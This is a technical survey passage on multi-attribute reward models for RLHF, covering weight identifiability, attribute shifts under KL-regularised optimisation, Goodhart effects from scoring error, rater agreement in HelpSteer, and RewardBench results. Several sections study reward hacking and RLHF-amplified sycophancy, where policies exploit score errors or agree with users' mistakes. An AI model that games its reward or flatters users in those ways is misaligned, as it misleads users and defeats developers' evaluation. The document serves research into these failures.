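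### Weights that preferences do not pin down

If two attributes always receive the same score c, then w_1·c + w_2·c = (w_1 + w_2)·c, so only their total weight matters. Weights of (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8) give every response the same reward, and no amount of preference data can distinguish them.

Real attributes are only nearly equal. In HelpSteer2, for example, helpfulness and correctness have a correlation of 0.94. If two scores are normally distributed with variance 1 and that correlation, the rewards under the two weightings correlate at 0.98 and rank only about 7% of random pairs differently. The high correlation also makes fitted weights unstable. In an ordinary linear regression, a correlation of 0.94 between two predictors makes the standard error of each coefficient 2.9 times what it would be if they were uncorrelated, and a Bradley–Terry fit behaves in much the same way. A gate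 that puts 0.8 on helpfulness and 0.2 on correctness may therefore reflect chance variation in the sample.

The choice of weights still matters once a policy trains on the reward. Suppose the policy finds a persuasive but wrong style of answer that raises helpfulness by one point and lowers correctness by one point. This change raises the reward by 0.6 if the weights are 0.8 on helpfulness and 0.2 on correctness, and lowers it by 0.6 if the weights are swapped. The rating data contain too few such responses to determine the weights, but optimisation can make them common.

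Weights also depend on the units of the scores. Doubling a score and halving its weight leaves the reward unchanged, so a weight of 0.2 on a score that ranges from 0 to 4 can affect the reward more than a weight of 0.8 on a score that stays close to 3. Multiplying each weight by the standard deviation of its score gives a fairer comparison, though it still divides credit arbitrarily between correlated attributes.

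### How optimisation moves each attribute

The objective from RLHF, average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model, has a known optimum. For a given prompt it is

π*(y) = π_0(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z,

where π_0 is the starting model and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Substituting π* into the definition of KL divergence and rearranging gives, for any policy π,

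(average of r under π) − β · KL(π ‖ π_0) = β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

The left side is the objective. The divergence on the right is never negative and is zero only when π = π*, so π* is the best policy. Real training only approximates π*, because networks have limited capacity and developers stop training before convergence.

Now suppose that the attribute scores of the starting model's responses to this prompt follow a joint normal distribution with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, which lists the variance of each attribute and its covariance with every other. Multiplying this density by e^(w·c/β) and completing the square gives another normal distribution with the same covariance and the mean

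μ + Σw/β.

For a single attribute, the shift equals its covariance with the whole reward, divided by β. The attribute's own weight appears in only one term of that covariance, so an attribute with zero weight still rises if it tends to accompany positively weighted attributes.

If correctness and verbosity each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.6, weights of (1, −0.6) shift correctness by (1 − 0.6 × 0.6)/β = 0.64/β and verbosity by (0.6 − 0.6)/β = 0. The table compares this case with no correction, and with the same correction under other correlations.

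| Weights (correctness, verbosity) | Correlation | Shift in correctness | Shift in verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.6 | 1/β | 0.6/β |
| (1, −0.6) | 0.6 | 0.64/β | 0 |
| (1, −0.6) | 0.9 | 0.46/β | 0.3/β |
| (1, −0.6) | 0.3 | 0.82/β | −0.3/β |

Responses therefore still grow longer when verbosity is left out of the reward, as HelpSteer2 did for training. The verbosity penalty stops this growth only at the correlation for which the developer chose it, and it reduces the gain in correctness by 36%.

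In the normal model the covariance never changes, so a correction that works at the start keeps working. With actual scores, the covariance may change as the policy changes, and the correction may stop working. For any distribution, the rate at which an attribute's average rises as 1/β increases equals its covariance with the reward under the current policy. If padding becomes the easiest way to get a high correctness score, and the correlation between verbosity and correctness scores on the policy's new outputs reaches 0.9, average verbosity rises by 0.3 for each further unit of 1/β.

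ArmoRM's verbosity correction has this weakness. Wang and colleagues fitted it on UltraFeedback, where the covariance may differ from the policy's own even at the start of training. Training shifts a policy's probabilities among responses to the same prompt, so the relevant covariance is the one within a prompt. A correlation over a pooled dataset also reflects which prompts tend to get long answers.

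Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, proved a version that needs no normal distribution. For any bounded property g of a response, the optimal policy changes the average of g by exactly Cov(g, e^(r/β))/Z, where the covariance is over the starting model's responses. (The paper's β is the inverse of the one here.) This is close to Cov(g, r)/β when β is large, but the two can have opposite signs when β is small. Suppose that all responses correcting a user's mistake have a reward of 1, while 99% of responses agreeing with the mistake have a reward of 0 and the other 1% have a reward of 10. Agreement has a lower average reward, 0.1 against 1, and at β = 10 the policy agrees less often than the starting model. At β = 1 the rare responses with a reward of 10 dominate, and the policy agrees far more often than the starting model.

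The theorem also gives the smallest penalty that keeps a yes-or-no attribute from becoming more common. Let m_1 be the average of e^(r/β) over responses with the attribute, and m_0 the average over responses without it. A penalty of λ divides m_1 by e^(λ/β), so the two averages become equal at λ = β · log(m_1/m_0). In the example, light training (β = 10) needs no penalty, but heavier training (β = 1) needs a penalty of 4.4.

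Shapira and colleagues tested the predicted direction of change on many questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's answer. For each question, a model wrote 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses, which they scored with public reward models. Agreeing responses had the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. As N grew, best-of-N sampling made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the rest, as the covariance predicts. Shapira and colleagues did not test the penalty itself. They warn that it needs a detector of agreement, and that optimising against a noisy detector risks exploiting its errors.

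### Error in the scores

Suppose a score c is true quality q plus an independent error e, where q and e are both normal with variance s². If c is the reward, it rises by Var(c)/β = 2s²/β. Quality and error each rise by s²/β, since Cov(q, c) = Cov(e, c) = s², so half of the measured gain is error. In general, quality accounts for Var(q)/(Var(q) + Var(e)) of the gain. Quality still improves, as in the case of independent noise that Gao and colleagues analysed, but more slowly than the score.

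Splitting a reward into many scores reduces this loss only if the heads make different errors. If ten heads measure the same quality with independent errors, averaging them cuts the error variance to a tenth and the error's share of the gain from 50% to 9%. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, the share falls only to 35%. ArmoRM's 19 heads seem likely to share errors because they are all linear functions of the same frozen internal state.

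Error also weakens corrections. Suppose that error contributes as much variance to the verbosity score in the earlier example as true verbosity does. The coefficient that makes the corrected correctness score uncorrelated with the verbosity score then drops from 0.6 to 0.3, and half of the original pressure towards long responses remains even though the measured correlation is zero.

These results assume that the error is independent of quality. A head that had learned the exact average quality of each kind of response, from unlimited and unbiased ratings, would not have errors of this type. Responses it scored 3 would have an average quality of 3, and the starting model's highest-scoring responses would be as good, on average, as their scores. Real heads fall short of this because of limited data, biased raters and unfamiliar text.

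Normal errors are also a mild case. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studied heavy-tailed errors, whose extreme values become rarer more slowly than any exponential. (Goodhart's law is the maxim that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.) The paper proved that if the reward is heavy-tailed under the starting model, some policies have an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from that model. Suppose the probability of an error above t is 1/t³. An error above 10,000 then has a probability of one in a trillion. A policy that raises this to one in a thousand gains at least 10 points of average reward, with a KL divergence of about 0.02. Making errors above a million occur once in 100,000 responses gives the same gain with a KL divergence of about 0.0003. With normal errors, the KL divergence needed for the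 same gain increases as the errors become more extreme.

If quality has light tails, a KL divergence near zero keeps average quality near its starting value, so almost all of the gain in reward is error. The theorem proves that such policies exist, but it doesn't show that training will find them. A weighted sum is as vulnerable to this problem as its worst head, because one heavy-tailed score with a positive weight makes the total heavy-tailed unless another score cancels it.

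The result is much better for light-tailed error. If the error is also independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, relaxing the KL penalty raises average quality without limit. An error that merely averages zero at every level of quality does not guarantee this. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which quality is standard normal and the error is zero, except on responses with quality between −1 and 1, where it has a standard deviation of 2. Extreme scores then come almost entirely from these middling responses, because a large error is more likely than exceptional quality. The paper gives the limit of average quality as 0. On these numbers it is actually 1, the top of the middling range, but either way stronger selection eventually stops improving quality.

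The reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined looked light-tailed. For Starling, a 7-billion-parameter model, they also used a gradient-based attack to search for high-scoring token sequences. The best one was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of about 13 and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. The search covered a tiny part of the possible text, so it could have missed a heavy tail. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the declines Gao and colleagues measured come from errors that depend on quality. Limiting the reward to a fixed range would remove the danger of heavy tails, but it would also erase any real differences beyond the limit.

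### Letting one attribute pay for another

A weighted sum lets a gain on one attribute make up for a loss on another, which Llama 2's safety switch guards against. This trade-off can also keep a balanced response from ranking first. Suppose three answers score (4, 0), (0, 4) and (1.8, 1.8) for helpfulness and safety. Under weights w and 1 − w, the balanced answer always gets 1.8, while the better of the other two gets at least 2. The balanced answer therefore never ranks first, although neither of the others beats it on both attributes. A weighted sum can only rank a response first if it lies on the outer (convex) boundary of the available scores, and the balanced answer lies inside that boundary.

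Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, change the scores before adding them. They replace each attribute's reward r_i by

u_i = log sigmoid(r_i − r_i^ref),

where r_i^ref is the reward of a reference response to the same prompt. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the sigmoid is the probability p_i that the response beats the reference on attribute i. Adding logarithms multiplies probabilities, so

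u_1 + … + u_K = log(p_1 · p_2 · … · p_K).

If the judgments on different attributes are independent given the prompt and response, the product is the probability that the response beats the reference on every attribute. The optimal policy is then the starting model multiplied by that probability raised to the power 1/β, so adding the attribute rewards acts like a logical AND.

A response that beats the reference with probability 0.9 on each of two attributes has the same total Bradley–Terry reward, 4.39, as a response with probabilities of 0.45 and 0.99. After the transform, the first has a joint probability of 0.81 and the second 0.45, so at β = 1 the policy favours the balanced response by 1.8 to 1. The answer that scored (1.8, 1.8) also wins. Its joint probability is 0.48, against 0.26 for each of its rivals, if the three sets of scores are Bradley–Terry rewards and the reference scores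 1 on both attributes.

The transform also gives diminishing returns. At β = 1, when a response's chance of beating the reference rises from 99% to 99.9%, its likelihood relative to the starting model grows about tenfold with raw rewards and about 1% with transformed rewards. This limits what a policy can gain by exploiting errors at the top of the scale. The reference is necessary because Bradley–Terry rewards for a prompt can be shifted by any constant, and a shift would change the result of a curved transform. The reference was a stock refusal when training for harmlessness alone, and an estimate of the 85th percentile of the starting model's rewards when training for helpfulness alone.

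Policies trained on the transformed sum to be both helpful and harmless did better than those trained on the best of nine weightings of the raw rewards. The measure was how often a response scored above the starting model's median on both attributes, according to a larger reward model not used to train the policies. That larger model was trained on the same preference data, so it may share some faults with the reward models used in training. In a separate test on helpfulness, neither the centring nor the log-sigmoid improved results without the other.

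The independence assumption is doubtful for attribute lists like those of ArmoRM and CB-RM. If responses are always either both correct and truthful or neither, a response with a 45% chance of each has a 45% chance of both, but the transformed sum implies 20%. The breakdown also becomes harder to interpret because, although the u_i still add up exactly, a one-point gain in safety adds a lot below the reference and almost nothing far above it, so no fixed weight describes how much safety matters.

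### Qualities outside the list

No combination rule directly rewards a quality that none of the scores measures. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) modelled an optimiser whose objective includes only some of the attributes a person values, where limited resources force trade-offs between them. They proved that if the optimisation converges, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the optimiser could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an included attribute, and score higher. The proof assumes that no KL penalty or similar restraint limits the optimiser. They note that the outcome need not be bad overall, and they need further conditions to show that the person ends up worse off.

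Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, model a policy that has partly learned what its developer wants. The policy divides a fixed budget of effort among several qualities, each with diminishing returns. A share s of its behaviour follows the reward's weights w_i, and the rest follows the true values v_i. A measured quality therefore has an effective weight of s·w_i + (1 − s)·v_i, and an unmeasured one only (1 − s)·v_i. The ratio of effective weight to true value, which they call the distortion index, is lowest for unmeasured qualities. They prove that the policy gives these qualities less effort than it would under the true values.

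Suppose correctness, helpfulness and candour each have a true value of 1, the reward gives the first two a weight of 1 and ignores candour, and s is 0.5. The effective weights are then 1, 1 and 0.5. If quality grows with the square root of effort, effort is proportional to the square of the effective weight, so candour gets 11% of the budget instead of a third, and the others get 44% each. This example also shows a mistake in the paper, which claims that a measured quality gets too much effort when its reward weight exceeds its true value. Correctness gets too much effort even though its weight equals its true value. Because the budget is fixed, whether a quality gets too much depends on how its index compares with the others.

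Neither model shows that an unmeasured quality must get worse during training. By the covariance formula, a quality improves, at least under light optimisation, if it correlates positively with reward across the starting model's responses. Wang and Huang compare the policy with an ideal one rather than with its starting point, so a quality can improve and still fall short of the ideal. They also acknowledge that correlated qualities soften the effect, since careful reasoning may improve coherence as well as correctness. How much the argument matters in practice therefore depends on whether qualities compete for effort. They probably do when a response has a length limit, but it is less clear that accuracy competes with politeness.

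Lengthening the list, for instance with a rubric for each prompt, narrows the gap but closes it only if the list becomes complete. Wang and Huang expect this to become harder for models that use tools, because each pair of tools can add a new quality to check, such as whether one tool's output is a suitable input for the other. Going from 10 tools to 20 raises the number of pairs from 45 to 190. They ran no experiments, but they propose testing this by giving the same model progressively more tools and measuring the qualities its evaluation leaves out.

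## What the attribute ratings show about raters

An attribute head learns its raters' average judgment, so the ratings limit what a breakdown by attribute can reveal. If annotators rated answers they liked higher on every attribute, the correctness head will partly measure how much they liked the answer, and no choice of weights can cleanly remove that effect. NVIDIA's HelpSteer and HelpSteer2 papers describe their annotators in enough detail to check for this pattern.

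### Scales, instructions and filtering

For HelpSteer, about 200 contractors in the United States rated 37,120 responses through Scale AI, a data-labelling company. Candidates had to pass an English assessment, take a training course and rate 35 sample responses in a final test. A single 43-billion-parameter model wrote four responses to each prompt, and one annotator rated each response independently of the other three.

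The written guidelines define every mark on every scale. A 2 for correctness, for example, means a mix of correct and incorrect information. Verbosity depends on what the user expects, so two answers of the same length can get different marks. A plain "yes" to a yes-or-no question is succinct, while an answer that restates the question and adds an explanation is verbose. In one of the worked examples, the prompt asks for a two-sentence summary of a passage about blue light, and the response copies the passage's first sentence. It gets 0 for helpfulness, 1 for correctness and 4 for coherence. The copied sentence is true, so the low correctness mark must be for what the response leaves out.

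For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues hired about 1,000 annotators and had at least three of them rate each response. Each annotator rated the two responses to a prompt one after the other, so that the difference between the ratings would better reflect the difference in quality. If the helpfulness ratings for a response differed by more than two points, two more annotators rated it, and the team kept the three ratings that agreed best. Scale AI removed annotators who often disagreed with the rest. Finally, NVIDIA dropped about 10% of the samples, whose helpfulness ratings still differed by more than two points. In total, the two companies discarded about half of all annotations, leaving 21,362 rated responses to 10,681 prompts.

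### How far the raters agreed

HelpSteer2 measures agreement between raters with a quadratic weighted Cohen's κ. This is 1 minus the ratio of the average squared gap between two raters' marks to the average squared gap expected if their marks were paired at random. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Because the gaps are squared, a disagreement between 0 and 4 counts sixteen times as much as one between 0 and 1.

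| Stage | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First ratings | 0.465 | 0.472 | 0.169 | 0.293 | 0.342 |
| After changes to the process | 0.706 | 0.715 | 0.387 | 0.416 | 0.536 |
| After the final filter | 0.791 | 0.793 | 0.428 | 0.427 | 0.548 |

The gain between the first two rows has two sources that the paper does not separate. The team clarified difficult cases, such as whether coherence should take earlier turns of a conversation into account, and this probably improved the ratings. The team also discarded ratings that disagreed, which raises κ even if nobody rates any better. Suppose three annotators rate a response 0, 3 and 4 for helpfulness, and two more rate it 1 and 4. The team keeps 3, 4 and 4 and drops the two low ratings. A new pair of annotators would therefore probably agree less than the last row suggests.

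NVIDIA applied the final filter only to the helpfulness ratings, yet agreement on correctness rose almost as much as agreement on helpfulness (0.078 versus 0.085). Agreement on complexity and verbosity rose by only about 0.01. Evidently, annotators who disagreed about how helpful a response was also tended to disagree about how correct it was.

Coherence has a low κ partly because nearly every response got a high mark, with an average of 3.64 out of 4. Two raters therefore often agree by chance, and κ discounts chance agreement. Whatever the cause, the coherence head of a reward model has a much noisier target to learn from than the helpfulness head. If one treats κ as the correlation between two raters, which is roughly right, about 31% of the variation in a three-rater average for coherence comes from who happened to rate the response, compared with 8% for helpfulness.

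### One impression or linked qualities

The halo effect, which the psychologist Edward Thorndike described in 1920, occurs when a rater's overall impression affects their ratings on every separate scale. In attribute ratings it would produce high correlations between scales, and some of the correlations with helpfulness are very high.

| Correlation with helpfulness | HelpSteer | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
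| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| Response length in characters | 0.20 | 0.08 |

A high correlation alone doesn't prove a halo effect, because a response with wrong facts is also less helpful. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay scoring, similarly notes that raw correlations between trait scores arise mostly because good writers tend to be good at several things.

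In the HelpSteer data, the other scales add little to correctness as predictors of helpfulness. Wang and colleagues predicted helpfulness from correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity with a linear regression, which explained 73.0% of the variance. They described all four attributes as significant contributors, but with 37,000 responses even a tiny contribution is statistically significant. Correctness alone explains 0.8525², or 72.7%, so the other three together add about 0.3 percentage points. Coherence adds almost nothing despite its 0.63 correlation with helpfulness, which is possible only if its correlation with correctness is roughly 0.7 to 0.8. That is high for two scales that the guidelines try to keep separate, though a model that loses track of its argument may well contradict itself and get facts wrong in the same response.

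HelpSteer2 allows a sharper test because it reports agreement between raters, measured by κ. Suppose each rating is the response's true value plus a deviation specific to the rater, and the deviations on the two scales are unrelated. Then the correlation between helpfulness and correctness cannot exceed the square root of the product of their agreement levels, even if the two qualities always coincide. This ceiling is √(0.791 × 0.793) = 0.79 for single ratings. Averaging three raters cancels some of the deviations and raises it to 0.92. The reported correlation of 0.94 exceeds both ceilings. The margin over 0.92 is small, and κ can be lower than the actual correlation between raters. If that correlation were 0.85, averages of three could reach 0.94, but only if helpfulness and correctness were the same quality. So either annotators carried their personal view of a response from one scale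 to the other, or the two scales measured one thing. In both cases, a reward model that reports them separately provides less information than it seems to.

The instructions probably account for part of this overlap. HelpSteer2 calls the scale "Correctness/Completeness", and a response must completely do the task in the prompt to earn a 4. A 4 for helpfulness requires it to be completely aligned with the spirit of the request. An annotator who followed these definitions would give similar marks on both scales even without a halo effect.

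The low correlations for verbosity and complexity are some evidence against a general halo, in which annotators give high marks on every scale to answers they like. These correlations rule out careless raters who ticked the same number everywhere. But neither end of either scale is better, so a rater who likes an answer has no reason to call it verbose. The correlations therefore don't rule out raters whose liking affected only the scales that express approval.

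The correlation between verbosity and helpfulness ratings fell from 0.26 in HelpSteer to 0.06 in HelpSteer2, which NVIDIA attributes to annotators being less influenced by length. That may be right, but the prompts and the models that wrote the responses also changed, and the responses were three times as long on average (1,493 characters against 497). Extra words are more likely to add something useful to a short answer than to a long one. Still, human helpfulness ratings in HelpSteer2 barely rise with verbosity, unlike most of ArmoRM's attribute scores.

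Several comparisons could separate a halo from a real link:

- One could correlate one annotator's helpfulness marks with another annotator's correctness marks for the same response. A real link between the qualities would survive the change of rater, but a personal impression would not. HelpSteer2 has three raters per response, so the raw annotations should allow this test.
- One could insert a false date into a clear, well-organised answer and change nothing else. Correctness should fall and coherence should not.
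- HelpSteer2's annotators also recorded how confident they were about correctness, including cases where they could not verify the key facts. If the correlation with helpfulness is much higher in those cases, annotators were probably filling the gap with their overall impression.

### Ratings made by language models

UltraFeedback replaces the annotators with GPT-4. According to Laguna and colleagues, it contains 63,967 prompts, each with four responses from a pool of 17 models, for a total of 255,864 responses. One model can apply the same instructions to all of them, which no group of 1,000 people can do. But the HelpSteer team declined to rely on such ratings because the biases of GPT-4 as a rater were unclear, especially when no human had checked the results. (OpenAI's terms, which forbid using its models' output to build competing ones, were another obstacle.)

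Later work supports some of this caution. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) had language models rate single responses ten times each with different random seeds. At least one in five ratings differed from the response's most frequent score. Scores also bunched near the top of the scale, so ties were common and better and worse responses had similar averages. Averaging repeated ratings would remove the random variation, but it can't add distinctions that the models don't make.

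*LLM Judges as Raters*, a preregistered study, measured the halo effect as the correlation that remains between trait scores after a statistical model accounts for differences between the essays. Across 12 language-model judges, the average was 0.26, with a range from 0.15 to 0.49. This was about the same as in one group of human raters and far more than in another. But the result depends heavily on the method. The human raters' figures ranged from 0.00 to 0.26 when the model was fitted to humans alone, and from 0.36 to 0.59 when it was fitted to the same human ratings together with the judges'. The paper concludes that halo figures cannot be compared across studies that use different procedures, and it applies this warning to its own planned comparison.

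A common precaution is to have the judge assess one criterion at a time. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) did this in its main runs, citing earlier research on halo effects in people and related effects in language models. Separate assessment keeps a judge from adjusting its mark for honesty to match a mark for helpfulness it has just given. But the judge still reads the whole response each time, so a fluent answer could make the same favourable impression every time.

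CB-RM's labels look more exposed than HelpSteer's to a general opinion of the response, because CB-RM's judge decided which of two responses was better on each attribute. That question is clear for coherence or honesty, but for verbosity "better" could mean longer or more suitable in length. HelpSteer's annotators instead rated verbosity on a neutral scale from succinct to verbose, which protects the rating from their general opinion.

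The reliability of LLM judges also varies by attribute, as it did among NVIDIA's annotators. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that judges agreed fairly well on visible features, such as whether a response to a prompt about violence was a refusal, but poorly on cultural sensitivity. The language of the response also changed the results. Individual judges were reasonably consistent with themselves, so repeated ratings from one judge would not reveal the disagreement between judges.

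Judges who agree on attribute ratings can still disagree about which response is better overall. *JudgeProfile* (2026) documents this across 87 attributes, from humour and politeness to groundedness. The judges may weigh the attributes differently, or they may respond to something that none of the 87 describes. More ratings of the same attributes can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Features found in the preferences themselves

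*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) presents WIMHF, a three-step method that looks for the features that distinguish the winning responses in preference data, instead of using a list chosen in advance. It uses only comparisons.

1. A standard embedding model turns each response into a list of numbers that represents its content and style. WIMHF subtracts one response's list from the other's and trains a sparse autoencoder on the differences. This is a small network that must reconstruct its input from a few active features, here about 4 of 32 for each pair.
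2. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is especially strong and describes what separates the two responses, for example "uses emojis". Another model then applies that description to 300 new pairs. The researchers keep the feature only if these labels correlate significantly with its actual values.
3. A logistic regression estimates how much each feature changes the chance that a response wins, while holding the difference in word count constant.

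The last step resembles a reward model with fixed weights, except that each feature describes a pair of responses, so a single response has no score of its own.

Movva and colleagues distinguish the preferences a dataset can measure from those its annotators express. If the two responses in a pair never differ in some quality, annotators can't reveal a preference about it. For example, researchers asked people to start conversations about values for both the PRISM and Community Alignment datasets. The PRISM responses came from 21 models and differed mainly in tone, style and whether they engaged with the question. For Community Alignment, one model wrote four responses with instructions to reflect diverse values, and these differed more in content.

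The researchers checked the features against written explanations that some Community Alignment annotators had given for their choices. A language model judged that 60% of these explanations matched at least one feature active in the pair, compared with 33% for four inactive features chosen at random. Some of the mismatch may come from the explanations themselves, since people often explain their choices briefly or inaccurately.

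#### Unwanted preferences

Raters had some preferences that no developer would want to train on. The clearest example came from LMArena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models. Holding length constant, a response that refused the user's request was 31 percentage points less likely to win. In the pairs where this feature was strongest, one response rightly refused a toxic request, and visitors overwhelmingly chose the other, which often supplied the harmful content. A response that avoided sexual roleplay or descriptions was 14 points less likely to win. Markdown formatting, with headings, lists and bold text, raised the chance of winning by 19 points.

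Annotators for HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic, disliked responses that expressed uncertainty or avoided a direct answer (−14 points). They may have wanted help wherever the model could give it, but a reward model could learn from their choices to penalise all uncertainty. In Community Alignment, responses that emphasised sustainability were 34 points less likely to win. Three quarters of those annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left, so hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation. Movva and colleagues examined the pairs and found that sustainability had little to do with the prompts. A reward model might still penalise an emphasis on sustainability in answers to questions where it is relevant.

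The same feature can also have opposite effects in different datasets. Flippant jokes helped a response win on Reddit and LMArena but hurt it in HH-RLHF. ArmoRM's gate can adapt to such differences only where the prompts differ, because its input doesn't identify the raters.

#### Re-labelling the worst pairs

WIMHF also identifies the comparisons in which an unwanted feature is strongest, so developers can correct them. Movva and colleagues swapped the winner and loser in up to 1,000 LMArena pairs with the highest values of the refusal feature, trained a 3-billion-parameter reward model on the data, and tested it on RewardBench 2. With the original labels, the model scored 8.9% on the safety questions, where guessing gives 25%. After 1,000 swaps, it scored 46.2%. Its accuracy on the rest of the benchmark, including mathematics and instruction following, stayed within the original model's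 margin of error.

The original model's score of 8.9% means that it had learned to prefer unsafe answers, which is worse than knowing nothing about safety. A thousand corrections undid much of that preference, but the score is still below 50%. The researchers did not train a policy on either reward model in this experiment, so it shows a change in the reward model's preferences, not in what a language model would then write. The method also depends on the strongest examples being correct refusals. Further down the ranking, the same feature may pick out needless refusals, and swapping those labels would teach the reward model to favour them.

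The correction affects how models are evaluated as well as how they are trained. When Movva and colleagues recalculated LMArena's ratings with the swapped labels, 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro.

### Biases that a fixed list hides

None of HelpSteer's five scales covers refusals, formatting, humour or expressed uncertainty, so a bias about one of these shows up in the ratings for another attribute. The lowest helpfulness mark, for example, is for a response that completely misses what the user wanted, and a refusal could easily receive it. If LMArena's visitors had rated responses on these scales, their preference for harmful answers would have looked like a preference for helpful ones, and helpfulness would have appeared to contribute heavily to the scores of a reward model trained on their marks.

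Better instructions can prevent some of this. Under HelpSteer2's guidelines, a response that declines a task because it has no internet access should get higher marks than one that makes up facts. Annotators also gave every response a pass or fail for safety, although the reward model's five scores don't include that rating. But guideline writers can only cover cases they foresee, and few would have thought to include a rule about irrelevant mentions of sustainability.

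Filtering for agreement can hide another kind of bias. Movva and colleagues estimated how much each feature's effect varied among Community Alignment annotators, and found that the choice between paragraphs and bullet points was by far the most divisive. Most annotators preferred bullet points, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. In HelpSteer2, annotators with an unusual but consistent taste would have been more likely to lose their ratings to the filters, because their taste looks like error. Wang and colleagues recognised this risk and set the final threshold at two points partly to leave room for individual preferences. Even so, an average of 3 after filtering could mean that everyone found an answer fairly good or that the ratings of people who disliked it were removed.

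The discovered features do not cover correctness, the quality that matters most in HelpSteer. Text embeddings are unlikely to capture whether an answer is correct, so Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively right answers, such as mathematics and coding problems, before the analysis. They also note that a short description never captures a feature completely, and that the regression shows which features are associated with winning, not which ones cause it. WIMHF could not have found that annotators prefer confident errors to hesitant truths, because it has no measure of truth. Finding that would require someone to check the facts and record the result on a separate scale. HelpSteer's correctness marks would provide this if they did not follow helpfulness so closely.

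## Tests on held-out comparisons

Ratings limit what a reward model can learn. To find out what it did learn, researchers run it on responses it never saw in training. Some tests measure accuracy, meaning how often the model gives the better response the higher reward. Others check separation, meaning whether a score such as "correctness" tracks correctness rather than length, tone or general approval.

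### Accuracy on RewardBench and its successor

*RewardBench* (2024) is the source of the ArmoRM and HelpSteer2 scores above, and guessing on it gives 50%. Besides Chat Hard, it has Chat items that pair a good response with a bad one, Safety items that pair a refusal with a compliant answer, and Reasoning items that pair correct with incorrect mathematics or code. The overall score is the average of the four category accuracies, with mathematics and code weighted equally within Reasoning. Scores that also include Prior Sets, such as ArmoRM's 89.0, are lower.

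To build a harder test, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) collected new prompts from people for *RewardBench 2* instead of reusing prompts from existing evaluations. According to *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), the benchmark has 1,865 cases in six subsets: Factuality, Focus, Math, Precise Instruction Following, Safety and Tie. Outside the Tie subset, each prompt has one chosen and three rejected responses. The model must rank the chosen one first, so random guessing is right 25% of the time.

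Models score about 20 points lower on the new benchmark than on the old one. Part of that drop may come from the format, because the chosen response now has to outscore three rejected responses instead of one. A model that ranks 90% of pairs correctly would do this only 73% of the time (0.9³) if its errors were independent. Real errors overlap, because a chosen response that the model scores too low tends to lose to several rivals at once, so the format probably accounts for less than 17 points of the drop.

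Attribute-based models led RewardBench for part of 2024. NVIDIA's 340-billion-parameter HelpSteer2 model, Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, ranked first in June with 92.0, but by October several single-score models had passed it, the best of them with 94.1. NVIDIA's next dataset paper, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (May 2025), described two kinds of reward model, neither with attribute heads. One is a conventional single-score model, and the other writes a critique of the response and then derives a score from it. This generative kind failed when the team started from Llama 3.3 70B and worked only when they started from a model that reasons before it answers.

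The 2024 scores therefore do not establish where ArmoRM or Nemotron would rank on RewardBench 2 in 2026. Comparisons with language-model judges need extra care. In *Beyond Rubrics*, a judge sees all four responses side by side and picks the best, whereas a reward model scores each response separately.

### Five attributes against one score

Differences between leaderboard scores reflect training data and model size as much as design. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, largely avoided this problem by training every version from the same model, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, on the same HelpSteer2 responses. The same annotators rated the responses on five attributes and compared the two responses to each prompt. They could call one slightly better, better or much better, but could not declare a tie. After filtering, 7,118 comparisons remained.

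The comparisons contained some information that the ratings lacked. Preferences correlated at 0.90 with differences in helpfulness ratings, but when two responses had the same rating, annotators consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases.

The team multiplied the Bradley–Terry loss by 1, 2 or 3 according to the strength of the preference, so a "much better" pair counts three times as much as a "slightly better" one. They call this the scaled version.

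| Training method | Overall | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on five attributes | 92.4 | 95.0 | 85.5 | 94.0 | 95.1 |
| Regression on helpfulness only | 93.0 | 97.2 | 84.2 | 94.6 | 95.8 |
| Bradley–Terry | 91.5 | 97.5 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 97.9 |
| Scaled Bradley–Terry | 92.7 | 97.8 | 83.5 | 93.2 | 96.0 |
| Scaled Bradley–Terry, starting from the helpfulness regression | 93.7 | 98.0 | 85.7 | 94.3 | 96.7 |

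With 2,985 items and accuracy near 92%, the standard error of each score is about half a point. The 0.6-point lead of the helpfulness-only model therefore does not show that the other four attributes do harm, though nothing suggests that they help overall. The five-attribute model did better only on Chat Hard, by 1.3 points. These results fit the rating data, in which helpfulness and correctness are very strongly correlated. Wang and colleagues also conclude that ratings and comparisons work about equally well if the loss uses the strength of the preference. Combining them worked best. To reach 94.1, the team took the last model in the table and moved its parameters further in the direction training had moved them, by a factor they found through a search.

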